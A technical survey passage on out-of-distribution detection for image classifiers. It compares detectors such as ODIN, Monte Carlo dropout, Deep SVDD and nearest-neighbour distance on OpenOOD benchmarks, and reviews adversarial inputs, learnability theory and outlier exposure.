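Abstention thresholds can also become miscalibrated when the mix of requests changes. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tested a system that either answers a request or abstains. When the share of requests outside its scope rose to 30%, the precision of its answers fell to 75.3%. Reweighting the calibration data with the correct new share restored precision to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests.

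## Measured performance on shared benchmarks and under attack

Calibration can give any score the same false-alarm rate, so detectors differ in how many outliers they catch at that rate. Papers that propose new detectors seldom measure this on the same data. Zhang and colleagues surveyed the test sets used in more than a hundred recent papers and found no consistent pattern. Some researchers had also tuned or trained their detectors on the outliers they used in the final test. In response, Zhang's team built OpenOOD v1.5, a benchmark that runs about 40 methods through the same tests.

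### How OpenOOD v1.5 works

The benchmark uses CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K and a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K as in-distribution datasets. Each comes with near and far outliers. For the two ImageNet datasets, the near outliers are SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 other classes in the larger collection that ImageNet-1K comes from, and NINCO, with 5,879 hand-picked images. The far outliers are nature photographs, textures and a varied set called OpenImage-O.

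An outlier set should contain no images of the known classes, because a detector is right to accept them. For the CIFAR-10 tests, the benchmark therefore excludes 1,203 TinyImageNet images and 1,305 scene photographs that overlap with the CIFAR-10 classes.

Methods with adjustable settings get a separate set of outliers for tuning, whose classes do not appear among the test outliers. This rules out the kind of tuning used in the original ODIN experiments, but it still helps the methods somewhat because the tuning outliers share a source with some of the test outliers. For CIFAR, the tuning images come from 20 classes of TinyImageNet, and the rest of TinyImageNet is one of the near test sets. For ImageNet, they come from OpenImage-O, which is also a far test set. A designer without a sample from the outliers' source may get somewhat worse results.

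### ODIN against the softmax score

Zhang and colleagues trained three ResNet-18 networks on each of the smaller datasets and used an existing ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K. The table gives AUROC in percent, with near outliers first and far outliers second. Nearest-neighbour distance compares an image's last-layer features with those of the training images. Its figure for near outliers on CIFAR-100 comes from *OODD* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which used the same benchmark.

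| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 88.0 / 90.7 | 80.3 / 77.8 | 83.3 / 90.1 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
| Softmax with a temperature | 88.1 / 91.0 | 80.9 / 78.7 | 83.7 / 90.8 | 77.1 / 87.6 |
| ODIN | 82.9 / 88.0 | 79.9 / 79.3 | 80.3 / 91.7 | 74.8 / 89.5 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 90.6 / 93.0 | 80.2 / 82.4 | 81.6 / 93.2 | 71.1 / 90.2 |

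ODIN does worse than the plain softmax score on the near outliers of all four datasets. It does better on far outliers, except on CIFAR-10, the dataset on which it first became known for good results. Temperature scaling alone beats the softmax score in every column, though by at most 2.3 points. This fits the earlier evidence that the pixel step is the riskier part of ODIN, although ODIN and temperature scaling alone may also have used different temperatures.

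In the original paper, ODIN had a lower FPR95 than softmax on every set of outliers, partly because of the choice of test images. Zhang and colleagues excluded the shrunken TinyImageNet and LSUN images because shrinking had left visible artefacts that made detection trivial.

Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026) returned to the older kind of test in *DAVIS*. On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN raised the average AUROC over six far out-of-distribution datasets from 92.4% to 96.1%. At the usual threshold, ODIN accepted 2.9% of shrunken LSUN images as in-distribution, compared with 33.9% for softmax. For images of house numbers, ODIN accepted 33.1% and softmax 64.8%.

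The original result holds up, and the shrunken images inflate ODIN's scores. But the images can't explain the whole difference between the studies, because Hassan's team found gains on house numbers, textures and scenes too, which OpenOOD v1.5 also uses as far outliers. The rest presumably comes from how each group trained its networks and chose ODIN's settings.

### Dropout and one-class detectors

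OpenOOD v1.5 includes neither Monte Carlo dropout nor a one-class detector, but Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested both in its predecessor, *OpenOOD*, along with an ensemble of separately trained networks. Their far outliers differ slightly from those in v1.5, and they ran each method only once, so small differences may be due to chance. The last column of the table shows results for networks trained on six CIFAR-10 classes and tested on the other four.

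| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Held-out CIFAR-10 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 91.5 / 98.5 | 86.9 / 89.6 | 80.1 / 77.6 | 85.3 |
| ODIN | 92.4 / 99.0 | 77.5 / 81.9 | 79.8 / 78.5 | 72.1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.5 / 97.1 | 87.3 / 90.4 | 80.1 / 79.4 | 84.5 |
| Ensemble | 96.1 / 99.4 | 90.6 / 93.2 | 82.7 / 80.7 | 87.8 |
| Deep SVDD | 54.8 / 55.0 | 56.4 / 58.9 | 53.5 / 49.1 | 48.4 |

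Monte Carlo dropout stays within two points of the softmax score throughout, so the extra forward passes bring little benefit. The ensemble beats both in every column. This agrees with the smaller experiments of Djupskås and colleagues. There is no ImageNet result for dropout.

Deep SVDD, the one-class method, performs close to chance. The comparison puts it at a disadvantage, because it doesn't use class labels and must map ten or a hundred kinds of image close to a single centre. Ruff and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 94.8% on MNIST with one digit at a time as the normal class. With all ten digits as normal, it scores about 55% here, even though the outliers are letters, clothes and photographs. On a factory-inspection dataset with one type of product at a time, the same code reached 90.8%, so Deep SVDD seems to suit data of a single kind. On ImageNet it did not finish within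 the 48-hour limit.

Neither version of OpenOOD tests the classic one-class SVM. The closest evidence is the earlier comparison on text embeddings, where the SVM performed slightly worse than nearest-neighbour distance.

### No detector wins everywhere

Zhang and colleagues found that no method performed best on all their datasets. ASH, which removes most of a late layer's activations before scoring, reached 95.7% on the far outliers of ImageNet-1K, ten points above softmax, but 78.5% on those of CIFAR-10, twelve points below softmax. On near outliers, nearest-neighbour distance beat softmax on CIFAR-10 but scored five points below it on ImageNet-1K. GradNorm scored 90.3% on the far outliers of ImageNet-1K and 57.6% on those of CIFAR-10.

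The network matters as much as the data. Hassan and colleagues ran the same detectors on an older convolutional network (ResNet-50), a newer one (ConvNeXt-B) and a transformer (Swin-B), all trained on ImageNet-1K. The table gives the average AUROC over five sets of far outliers:

| Detector | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 83.0% | 74.3% | 81.8% |
| ODIN | 87.7% | 59.0% | 46.4% |
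| Energy score | 87.0% | 87.3% | 62.5% |
| ASH | 94.3% | 86.0% | 16.5% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 81.8% | 86.8% | 87.0% |

ODIN beats softmax by almost five points on the first network but falls below chance on the third. ASH does even worse, with an AUROC of 16.5%, which means it usually ranks an outlier as more familiar than a real ImageNet picture. Reversing the sign of its score would correct the ranking, but a designer without outliers to test on couldn't know that. Hassan and colleagues attribute these failures to the newer networks' layer normalisation and smoother replacements for ReLU, which make the features of familiar and outlier images overlap more.

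The paper's own method adds the spread of each feature across the image to its average. Combined with nearest-neighbour distance, the method reached 91.6% on Swin-B. Its best result on ResNet-50, 95.0%, required combining it with a different score.

Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) propose the Vendi Novelty Score in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. It measures how much an input would add to the diversity of the training features in the classes to which the network assigns high probability. They tuned it on images of random noise. Its AUROC averaged 88.5% over three ImageNet networks and five outlier sets, against 81.7% for softmax and 62.1% for ASH. The gain was smaller on SSB-hard, the hardest set, from 70.9% to 75.2%.

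The OODD method of Yang, Zhu and colleagues achieved a larger gain by storing the test inputs that look most like outliers and comparing later inputs with them. On CIFAR-100, it reached 93.6% for far outliers, compared with 82.4% for nearest-neighbour distance. For near outliers, the scores were much closer, at 82.1% and 80.2%. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the other detectors score each input without using earlier test inputs.

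Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that no score is universally better than another. Suppose an old score ranks input $x$ above input $y$ and a new score doesn't. If every familiar input is $x$ and every outlier is $y$, the old score has an AUROC of 1 and the new one at most 0.5. A new score can therefore be at least as good in every case only if it keeps the old order, and then its AUROC is the same (leaving ties aside).

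The case in the proof is artificial, and a score can still be better in practice. But gains on one dataset may not carry over to another. Wang and Xiao tuned a refinement that moves each image's features towards those of the known classes. It raised AUROC on held-out ImageNet-1K data from 71.8% to 72.9%. With the same settings, it lowered AUROC in all nine runs on the other three datasets.

### Familiar classes that look different

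The full-spectrum version of OpenOOD v1.5 is the test described at the start. It includes pictures of known classes with a changed appearance, which lower most detectors' scores on near outliers by more than ten points. The corrupted pictures among them cover 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, at five strengths.

The classifier is often wrong about the changed pictures. Its accuracy is 54.4% on the mixed test set, compared with 76.2% on the standard one. Some of the extra alarms, which Zhang and colleagues regard as a fault, therefore stop a wrong label. An AUROC that counts all changed pictures as "in" doesn't distinguish these useful alarms from the useless ones.

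Two approaches reduced the loss in performance. A detector that first sorts images into broad groups of classes had the smallest drop, from 72.9% to 66.2%. The other, AugMix, trains the classifier on mixtures of each image with altered copies of it. With a detector that compares an image's features to a stored template for each class, AugMix raised the full-spectrum AUROC on near outliers from 61.2% to 69.7%. It also raised the classifier's accuracy by about three points, so it is worth trying under either way of counting alarms.

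### The Invisible Gorilla effect

Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, describe a case where outliers were easier to detect when they more closely resembled the training data, contrary to the assumption behind the division into near and far outliers. They tested whether detectors would flag photographs with ink on the skin, using skin-lesion classifiers trained on images without ink marks. Most detectors caught red ink, which resembles a lesion, more easily than black, green or purple ink. For the Mahalanobis detector, AUROC was 31.5% higher with red ink than with black.

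The name refers to an experiment in which people counted passes between basketball players in white shirts. Many of the people counting failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit walking through the scene.

The study covers 40 detectors, three types of network and seven tests on skin photographs, chest X-rays and factory products. Anthony's team labelled 11,355 images by the colour of the foreign object. To check whether colour affected detection, they recoloured the colour charts in some skin photographs, turning lesion-coloured charts black and giving the others the colour of a lesion. Most detectors did better on the lesion-coloured versions, as they had with the original images.

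The X-ray experiment changed the training data instead. The classifier was trained to recognise enlarged hearts, which appear bright, and the outliers were X-rays with a small added square. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 6.3% lower for the darkest squares than for the brightest. When the researchers darkened the hearts in all the images and trained new classifiers, the pattern reversed, and AUROC was 4.3% lower for the brightest squares. The squares were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the features the classifier had learned.

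Detectors that use a network's internal features lost an average of 7.1 points from lesion-like to other colours. Those that use its outputs or last features lost an average of 1.5, and the softmax score, ODIN and Monte Carlo dropout each lost less than two. Deep SVDD lost more than ten. The output-based detectors were weaker on the colour charts to begin with, so their smaller losses do not indicate better detection.

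Anthony and colleagues attribute the larger losses to how feature-based detectors measure distance. Mahalanobis distance gives little weight to directions in which the training features vary a lot. In the skin classifier, the better a direction separated the ink colours, the higher its variance tended to be (rank correlation 0.47). A large change of colour can therefore add little to the distance.

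Removing the five most colour-sensitive directions narrowed the gap, even when the directions came from colour charts and the test used ink. But finding them requires examples of foreign objects in different colours. Varying the colours during training doesn't require such examples, but it helped some detectors and hurt others. Strong variation also lowered classification accuracy by 5.5 points.

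The study reports each detector at its best settings, so a deployed detector would probably do worse. Two of the factory tests also have fewer than 20 outlier images each. The skin results are more reliable, and they matter in practice because the classifier's accuracy fell by 20 points on photographs with purple ink, one of the colours that detectors tended to miss.

### Deliberately altered inputs

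The inputs discussed so far were not designed to defeat the detector. An attacker who can alter an input might try to make an outlier pass as familiar, or make a familiar input set off an alarm. Adding a detector creates the second weakness, since a system without one raises no alarms. Zhang and colleagues cite 2023 work by Inkawhich and colleagues showing that detectors give an attacker more ways to interfere and that existing methods are easy to defeat.

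Small changes to an image can be enough to make ODIN misclassify it, because a change of at most $\varepsilon$ in each pixel value can move the average logit gap up or down by about $\varepsilon$ times the gradient's 1-norm. In the earlier example, ODIN gave a familiar image a value of 5.86 and an outlier 5.43, so a threshold of 5.6 separated them. Suppose someone shifts every pixel value by one brightness step, 1/255, before ODIN processes the images. If the gradients stay the same, the outlier's value can rise by 1.2 to about 6.6 and the familiar image's value can fall by 2.4 to about 3.5, so the detector gets both wrong. The familiar image's value moves further because its gradient is larger, and ODIN relies on familiar images having larger gradients.

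Unaltered photographs can defeat a detector if someone selects them for that purpose. ImageNet-O contains pictures of unknown classes chosen because a ResNet-50 gave them high confidence. The set shows how far such a selection carries over to other detectors, though Zhang and colleagues consider it a biased test because of how the pictures were chosen. Hassan and colleagues found that the softmax score on a ResNet-50 and ODIN both accepted all of these outliers at the usual threshold, with AUROCs of 28.6% and 40.2% respectively. The softmax score on Swin-B did little better than chance, with an AUROC of 55.5%. Nearest-neighbour distance on the ResNet-50 reached 81.2%, though a selection aimed at that score would presumably have lowered it more.

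Calibration does not protect against attacks that alter inputs, because the altered inputs are not exchangeable with the calibration set. A detector that keeps learning during use, such as OODD, may also be vulnerable because an attacker who sends many inputs could influence what it stores. Detectors that store features of the training data, such as those based on nearest-neighbour distance, can also leak information about that data.

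Training on altered inputs recovers some robustness, but in the noise experiments of Hein and colleagues the benefit did not extend to near outliers.

A certified bound goes further and limits what any alteration of a given size can do. The one-class SVM with a Gaussian kernel has a simple one. The kernel $e^{-r^2/c}$ never changes faster than $\sqrt{2/(ec)}$ per unit of distance, where $e\approx2.718$, and the SVM's weights sum to one. For any change $\delta$ to the input,

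$$
|s(x+\delta)-s(x)|\le\sqrt{\frac{2}{ec}}\;\lVert\delta\rVert
$$

With $c=1$, the constant is about 0.86. In the example with training points 0, 1 and 3, the input 2 scored 0.256 and the threshold was 0.434, so no change smaller than $(0.434-0.256)/0.86\approx0.21$ can get the input accepted. The accepted region ends at 1, so the true distance is 1, and the bound is valid but loose.

Tiny changes across an image add up, so changing each of a CIFAR image's 3,072 values by one brightness step gives a total change of length 0.22. A wider kernel lowers the constant, but it also brings the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs closer together. If the SVM works on a network's features, the bound limits only the effect of changes in those features. A small change in the pixels can change the features a lot, so a guarantee for the whole detector also needs a limit on how much the network can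 amplify a change.

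## What can be detected without examples of the outliers

The ranking of detectors changes from one set of outliers to another, and statistical theory explains why. A designer who knew the distribution of the outliers, $p_{\text{out}}$, as well as that of the training data, $p_{\text{in}}$, could build the best possible detector from the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, apply the lemma to this task. The detector computes the likelihood ratio

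$$
\Lambda(x)=\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}
$$

and rejects $x$ if the ratio exceeds a cut-off. No other detector with the same false-alarm rate misses fewer outliers, and no other score has a higher AUROC.

Suppose the designer can tolerate a 5% false-alarm rate. Rejecting a small region of inputs uses up some of that 5%, in proportion to $p_{\text{in}}$, and catches some outliers, in proportion to $p_{\text{out}}$. The designer should first reject the regions with the highest ratio $p_{\text{out}}/p_{\text{in}}$, because they catch the most outliers per false alarm.

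A detector trained only on familiar data has no estimate of $p_{\text{out}}$, so its designer has to assume something about the outliers. Choosing a score amounts to making such an assumption, even if the designer never states it.

### One training distribution, three kinds of outlier

Suppose the training data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written $N(0,1)$. A common rule rejects inputs where the training density is low, which at a 5% false-alarm rate means values above 1.96 or below −1.96. The table compares this rule with the best rule for each of three outlier distributions at the same false-alarm rate.

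| Outliers | Best rule | Caught by the best rule | Caught by the low-density rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $N(2,1)$ | Reject above 1.64 | 64% | 52% |
| $N(-2,1)$ | Reject below −1.64 | 64% | 52% |
| $N(0,0.1^2)$ | Reject between −0.063 and 0.063 | 47% | 0% |

If the training data follow $N(0,1)$ and the outliers follow $N(2,1)$, the ratio of outlier density to training density is $e^{2x-2}$. This rises with $x$, so the best detector rejects only the upper tail and catches almost none of the outliers from $N(-2,1)$. Rejecting points where the training density is low is a reasonable compromise between the two cases, but it fails completely when the outliers are concentrated near 0, where the training density is highest.

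A better model of the training data doesn't necessarily detect outliers better. Li and colleagues give an example in which the training data come from $N(0,1)$, the outliers come from $N(2,1)$, and the score is the density of a model $N(\mu,1)$. With $\mu=0$ the model is exactly right, and its AUROC is 85.5%. As $\mu$ moves towards minus infinity, the model fits the training data worse, but its AUROC approaches 92.1%, the best possible.

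The same thing happens with images. As Zhang and Wischik recount, Nalisnick and colleagues trained a generative model on CIFAR-10 and found that it assigned a higher density to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own test images. Their explanation was that the house numbers lie inside the CIFAR-10 distribution, with about the same mean but less variation. High dimension adds to the problem. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values, and in a standard normal distribution with that many dimensions, nearly every sample lies about 55 units from the origin, even though the density is highest at the origin.

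Density also depends on how the data are recorded. Suppose a sensor's normal readings are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they all have the same density. If the software stores the square of each reading, the density is lowest near 1, and a rule that rejects low-density points rejects the highest readings first. If it stores the square root, the density is lowest near 0, and the same rule rejects the lowest readings first. The likelihood ratio stays the same, because recoding multiplies both densities by the same factor at each point.

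Some researchers instead test for typicality, which means checking whether an input has the properties that most samples share. Li and colleagues object that the result depends on which property the designer picks. In the 3,072-dimensional example, the origin is very unusual if the property is distance from the origin, but typical if the property is the average of the components.

The low-density rule is best if outliers are spread evenly over the input space, since $p_{\text{out}}$ is then constant. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) proves that ranking inputs by their exact density is equivalent to ranking them with an ideal classifier trained to tell the data from uniform noise. For photographs, learning to recognise such noise does little to help detect new classes.

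Zhang and Wischik also work out an outlier distribution for detectors that use the entropy $H(x)$ of a classifier's prediction, a close relative of the softmax score:

$$
p_{\text{out}}(x)\propto e^{H(x)}\,p_{\text{in}}(x)
$$

With ten classes, $e^{H(x)}$ ranges from 1 for a fully confident prediction to 10 for one that is uniform over the classes. The implied outliers are therefore training images, with ambiguous ones over-represented. Other increasing functions of the entropy would give the same ranking and slightly different outliers, but none would put an outlier where the training data never occur, so this assumption doesn't cover an aeroplane shown to a cat-and-dog classifier.

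### What each design assumes

| Design | Data needed | Question answered | Implied outliers | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM | Familiar inputs without labels | Is the input close to the training points? | Spread evenly around the data | Accepts an outlier whose difference the distance barely reflects |
| ODIN | A trained classifier and, in the original version, sample outliers | Does one class clearly lead, and does a tiny pixel change widen its lead? | Images with no clear leading class | Accepts a red pepper as an apple |
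| Monte Carlo dropout | A network trained with dropout | Do the thinned networks disagree? | Inputs whose label the training data leave open | Accepts an outlier on which all passes agree |

A larger sample of familiar data can improve the answers to these questions. Learning theorists have studied whether it can also make up for the missing outliers.

### When no algorithm can succeed

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, consider a set of possible situations, each consisting of a training distribution and an outlier distribution. An algorithm receives $n$ training inputs and returns a detector. They call detection learnable if a single algorithm comes within some error $\varepsilon(n)$ of the best available detector in every situation, with $\varepsilon(n)$ shrinking to zero as $n$ grows.

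If the set contains every possible situation, detection is not learnable, except in the trivial case where the algorithm has only one option. The proof relies on overlap between the training and outlier distributions. For example, with training data from $N(0,1)$ and outliers from $N(2,1)$, the threshold with the fewest errors is 1 if half of all inputs are outliers, but about 2.1 if one in ten is. The training data have the same distribution in both cases, so no algorithm can choose the right threshold for both.

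AUROC doesn't depend on the share of outliers, but the score that maximizes it still depends on their distribution, which can't be determined from the training data. The best score for detecting outliers from $N(2,1)$ reaches an AUROC of 92.1%, as does the best score for $N(-2,1)$, but the two scores rank inputs in opposite orders. A single score can average at most 85.5% over the two cases.

Fang and colleagues then assume there is no overlap, so a perfect detector exists in every situation, but detection can still be impossible to learn. The VC dimension of a set of candidate classifiers is the largest number of points that the candidates can label in every possible way. In ordinary supervised learning, a finite VC dimension is enough for learning to succeed. For outlier detection, Fang and colleagues prove that a finite VC dimension makes learning impossible if every input is rejected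 by at least one candidate and the candidates can accept infinitely many inputs.

They had conjectured that a finite VC dimension would suffice whenever the set of candidates contains a perfect detector. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) disprove this in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, using candidates that each reject one number between 0 and 1 and accept all the others. The VC dimension of this set is only 1, but a finite sample of familiar numbers leaves infinitely many possibilities for the number to reject.

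Algorithms can guarantee little when the only assumption is that the distributions of normal inputs and outliers do not overlap. If a share $\alpha$ of the inputs are outliers, no algorithm can keep its expected error below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ for all such distributions. With 10% outliers, this bound is 9%, while accepting every input gives an error of 10%.

### Assumptions that restore success

Garov and Chaudhuri consider these results too pessimistic, partly because Fang and colleagues require one sample size to suffice in every situation. They also study a weaker standard that lets the algorithm keep requesting data until it has enough, with no limit known in advance. The table combines positive results from both papers. These results all depend on the assumption that outliers never fall where training data can occur.

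| Further assumption | A detector that works | Sample size known in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Outliers lie more than a known distance $\tau$ from any possible familiar input | Accept everything within $\tau$ of a training point | Only if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| The density of the familiar inputs, or of the outliers, changes gradually | Accept regions where the estimated familiar density is high, or small balls around training points | Only if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
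| The familiar region is convex and its distribution has a density | Accept the convex hull of the training points | No |
| Only finitely many inputs are possible | Accept only inputs already seen | Yes |

The rule for distant outliers detects every outlier, because none lies within $\tau$ of a training point. It raises false alarms until the training points cover the familiar region, which can take very many training points in high dimension. If the region is a cube with sides ten times $\tau$, covering it takes at least five points in one dimension and more than $10^{21}$ in twenty, unless the data cluster in a small part of the cube.

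Outliers near the familiar region are easier to detect if the density of familiar inputs has to fall smoothly to zero at the region's edge. Few familiar inputs then lie close to the edge, so a detector can reject that strip while wrongly rejecting few of them. Without this condition, a detector that accepts only the convex hull of its sample can fail even when the region is convex. If nearly all the data lie exactly on a circle, the hull of any finite sample touches the circle only at the sampled points, so the detector rejects almost every new familiar input.

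Fang and colleagues prove that, when in-distribution data and outliers don't overlap, fully connected networks using the softmax, temperature-scaled or energy score can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. If it is finite, a large enough network can learn detection, which they regard as support for these scores. But the theorem shows only that some way of setting the network's weights succeeds, not that ordinary classifier training does. The guarantee also has no practical value for digital images. Their number is finite, but a CIFAR image has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, which makes about $10^{7398}$ possible images.

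Fang and colleagues also obtain a positive result without assuming a finite input space. They assume that familiar inputs and outliers together fill a known region, that no part of this region has too little or too much probability, and that a limited set of candidates contains a perfect detector. The outliers can then be located from the training data, because they occupy the rest of the region. This is a strong assumption about the outliers, so the result agrees with the likelihood-ratio argument.

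We don't yet know whether near outliers are learnable in practice, because some of them may overlap with the training data. Fang and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

### Confidence and distance as the wrong questions

Li and colleagues object more specifically to what current detectors measure. A confidence score measures how sure a classifier is about which known label to assign, and a feature distance measures how far the input's features are from those seen in training. Neither is the probability that the input came from another distribution. They argue that refining the scores, however carefully, will not eliminate the resulting errors.

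Their broadest test used 14 ImageNet-1K classifiers and three sets of outliers: new classes from ImageNet-OOD, textures, and nature photographs. At the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of in-distribution images, the softmax score accepted an average of 66.5% of outliers (its FPR95). The max-logit, energy and entropy scores also averaged over 60%. An uninformative detector would accept 95% of outliers, so these scores are informative, but they still accept most outliers.

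Li and colleagues then looked at familiar photographs with more than one correct label, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse on it. It is reasonable for a classifier to divide its probability among the labels of such a photograph, even though the photograph is familiar. When only these photographs counted as in-distribution, the AUROC against ImageNet-OOD was about 0.6. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly finds that, in classifiers trained on wrongly labelled data, familiar images misclassified with low confidence received scores much like those of outliers.

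Outliers that look very different from the training data can still go undetected. Textures usually count as far outliers, but classifiers were so confident about pictures of striped textures that every confidence score did about as badly as guessing at detecting them.

Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and used dogs as the outliers. The network classified the known classes with 95% accuracy, but its features for dogs and cats almost entirely overlapped because training had not required it to distinguish them. The Mahalanobis detector, which relies on feature distances, had an AUROC of 53.7%.

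Even when features distinguish outliers from in-distribution data, it may not be possible to identify the useful features without examples of the outliers. On ImageNet classifiers, keeping only the feature directions most useful for detecting a particular outlier set raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than ten points on average. Finding those directions required the outliers, and directions chosen for one set made detection worse on others.

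Li and colleagues estimate the unavoidable part of the error by training a linear classifier on the features of both familiar images and outliers. They treat whatever it cannot separate as inseparable by any feature-based method. This probably overstates the unavoidable error, because a nonlinear classifier might separate more. The gap between this classifier and ordinary detectors is stronger evidence, since it shows how much the detectors lose by not having examples of the outliers.

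### Epistemic uncertainty with unlimited data

Li and colleagues also object to detecting outliers by epistemic uncertainty, which Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles are meant to measure. This uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulate, even though outliers remain just as different from those data. With unlimited data, only one set of weights would remain plausible, and epistemic uncertainty would be zero for every input. They illustrate this with a Bayesian last layer that classifies aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, outlier detection got worse and approached the performance of a single network with fixed weights.

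The argument is strongest for detectors that use the confidence of the averaged prediction, because averaging makes little difference once the plausible weights give similar predictions. A detector that ranks inputs by epistemic uncertainty alone could still work. In Bayesian linear regression with one weight, the epistemic variance at input $x$ is roughly proportional to $x^2/n$. Increasing the number of training inputs from 100 to 10,000 makes this variance a hundred times smaller everywhere, but it is still 25 times as large at $x=5$ as at $x=1$. The ranking stays the same, although a detector that estimates very small variances from a few random passes may rank inputs wrongly because of noise.

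Monte Carlo dropout with a fixed dropout rate often has the reverse fault described earlier, a spread that doesn't shrink as data accumulate.

### Responses to the critique

Balachandran (2026) responds to Li and colleagues in *Decodable but Not Detectable* and calls the two sets of findings complementary. Balachandran tested detectors that measure how a network reacts when parts of it are masked. In 19 settings, a linear classifier trained with labelled outliers separated them from familiar inputs with an AUROC of 87% to 100%, and no detector built without examples of outliers matched its performance.

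The gap varied widely. For four held-out types of scanned document, the Mahalanobis detector reached 86% to 94%, compared with 96% to 99% for the classifier that had seen outliers. For newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, detectors without outliers reached only 51% to 60%, compared with 88% for the classifier. The mismatch Li and colleagues describe is therefore real, but in some tasks it lowers the score by only a few points.

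Poor results can come from a faulty test as well as from a misdirected score. One of Balachandran's tests treated memos as outliers although the network's training data included memos, and a detector's AUROC was 32.6%. It rose to 91.1% after Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained the network.

In some fields, access to outliers barely helps. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on 264 tasks that involved predicting materials' properties. The best detector that used no outliers averaged an AUROC of 53.1%, and a linear classifier trained on outliers averaged 54.3%. The networks' features apparently contained little usable information about which inputs were outliers, so a better score computed from the same features would not have helped much.

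### Far outliers and large-scale pretraining

Current detectors often work, and several reach AUROCs above 90% on far outliers without retraining the classifier. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that real data and benchmarks may have favourable properties that worst-case theorems ignore, such as a clear distance between familiar inputs and outliers. Such a detector may be enough for a camera that sometimes sends blank or scrambled frames, but it is hard to know in advance whether the outliers will be of this kind.

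Large-scale pretraining addresses the cause of the problem by giving a network features it would not have learned from its final task. The table shows the softmax score's FPR95 in Li and colleagues' tests of a standard ResNet-50 and ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data.

| Outliers | ResNet-50 | ViT-G/14 DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-OOD | 77.4% | 56.2% |
| Textures | 66.2% | 48.0% |
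| Nature photographs | 70.3% | 44.8% |

The larger model accepts far fewer outliers, but still about half of them. On ImageNet-OOD, even the linear classifier trained on the outliers with this model's features had an AUROC below 95%.

Part of the benefit of pretraining may come from having seen the outliers before. Li and colleagues found a sudden jump in performance on ImageNet-OOD among models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that contains the classes ImageNet-OOD treats as new. The improvement is useful to an operator whatever its cause, but it isn't detection without examples. Pretraining also takes a lot of data and computation, though designers can often download a pretrained model.

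*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) concluded that a model's accuracy is an unreliable guide to how well it detects outliers. The study compared 56 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in how they were trained, using 21 detectors and eight outlier sets. Across 54 models, Li and colleagues found that accuracy and detection performance rose together up to an ImageNet accuracy of about 75%, after which detection performance varied more.

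### Outlier exposure

The most direct reply to the likelihood-ratio argument is to supply some outliers. Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed in 2018, trains the classifier on a large and varied collection of other images along with the familiar ones. With $z$ for an image from that collection and $K$ known classes, the loss is

$$
\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\bigl[-\log p_y(x)\bigr]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\Bigl[-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(z)\Bigr]
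$$

The second term pushes the network towards equal probabilities, as does the penalty that Hein and colleagues applied to noise images. However, it uses real photographs, which are closer than noise to the outliers that a camera is likely to capture.

Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out what an ideal network would learn from this loss. Let $r(x)$ be the probability that $x$ came from the familiar data and not from the sample outliers, and let $q_y(x)$ be the probability of class $y$ if $x$ is familiar. The network then predicts

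$$
p_y(x)=r(x)\,q_y(x)+\frac{1-r(x)}{K}
$$

The softmax score of this prediction still depends on uncertainty about both the label and the source. With ten classes, an image that is 90% likely to be familiar and, if so, equally likely to be a cat or a dog scores $0.9\times0.5+0.01=0.46$. An image that is only 50% likely to be familiar, but would certainly be a dog if it were, scores $0.5+0.05=0.55$. The detector therefore ranks the second image as more familiar, although it is more likely to be an outlier. A binary classifier that estimates $r(x)$ alone would rank them correctly, provided that later outliers resemble the sample. In experiments by Bitterwolf and colleagues, the two approaches performed similarly when trained in the same way, so this flaw may matter little on common benchmarks.

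In *AOE*, Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) criticise the equal target probabilities. A school bus resembles a truck, and training a classifier of cats, dogs and trucks to ignore the resemblance can reduce the separation between familiar inputs and outliers. They instead use a softened version of the network's own prediction as the target. Compared with ordinary outlier exposure, this lowered FPR95 on CIFAR-100 by 9.1 points for far outliers but only 0.6 for near ones. On CIFAR-10 and a 200-class version of ImageNet, the reductions were between 2.0 and 2.6 points.

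Outlier exposure can make the classifier less accurate. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with sample outliers from TinyImageNet. Detection improved on most sets of new classes, though not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the TinyImageNet photographs. Accuracy fell on the CIFAR-10 test images, and it fell by more than 10% on pictures of the known classes that were corrupted or came from other collections. The training had lowered the network's confidence on a wide range of images, including some it could otherwise have labelled correctly.

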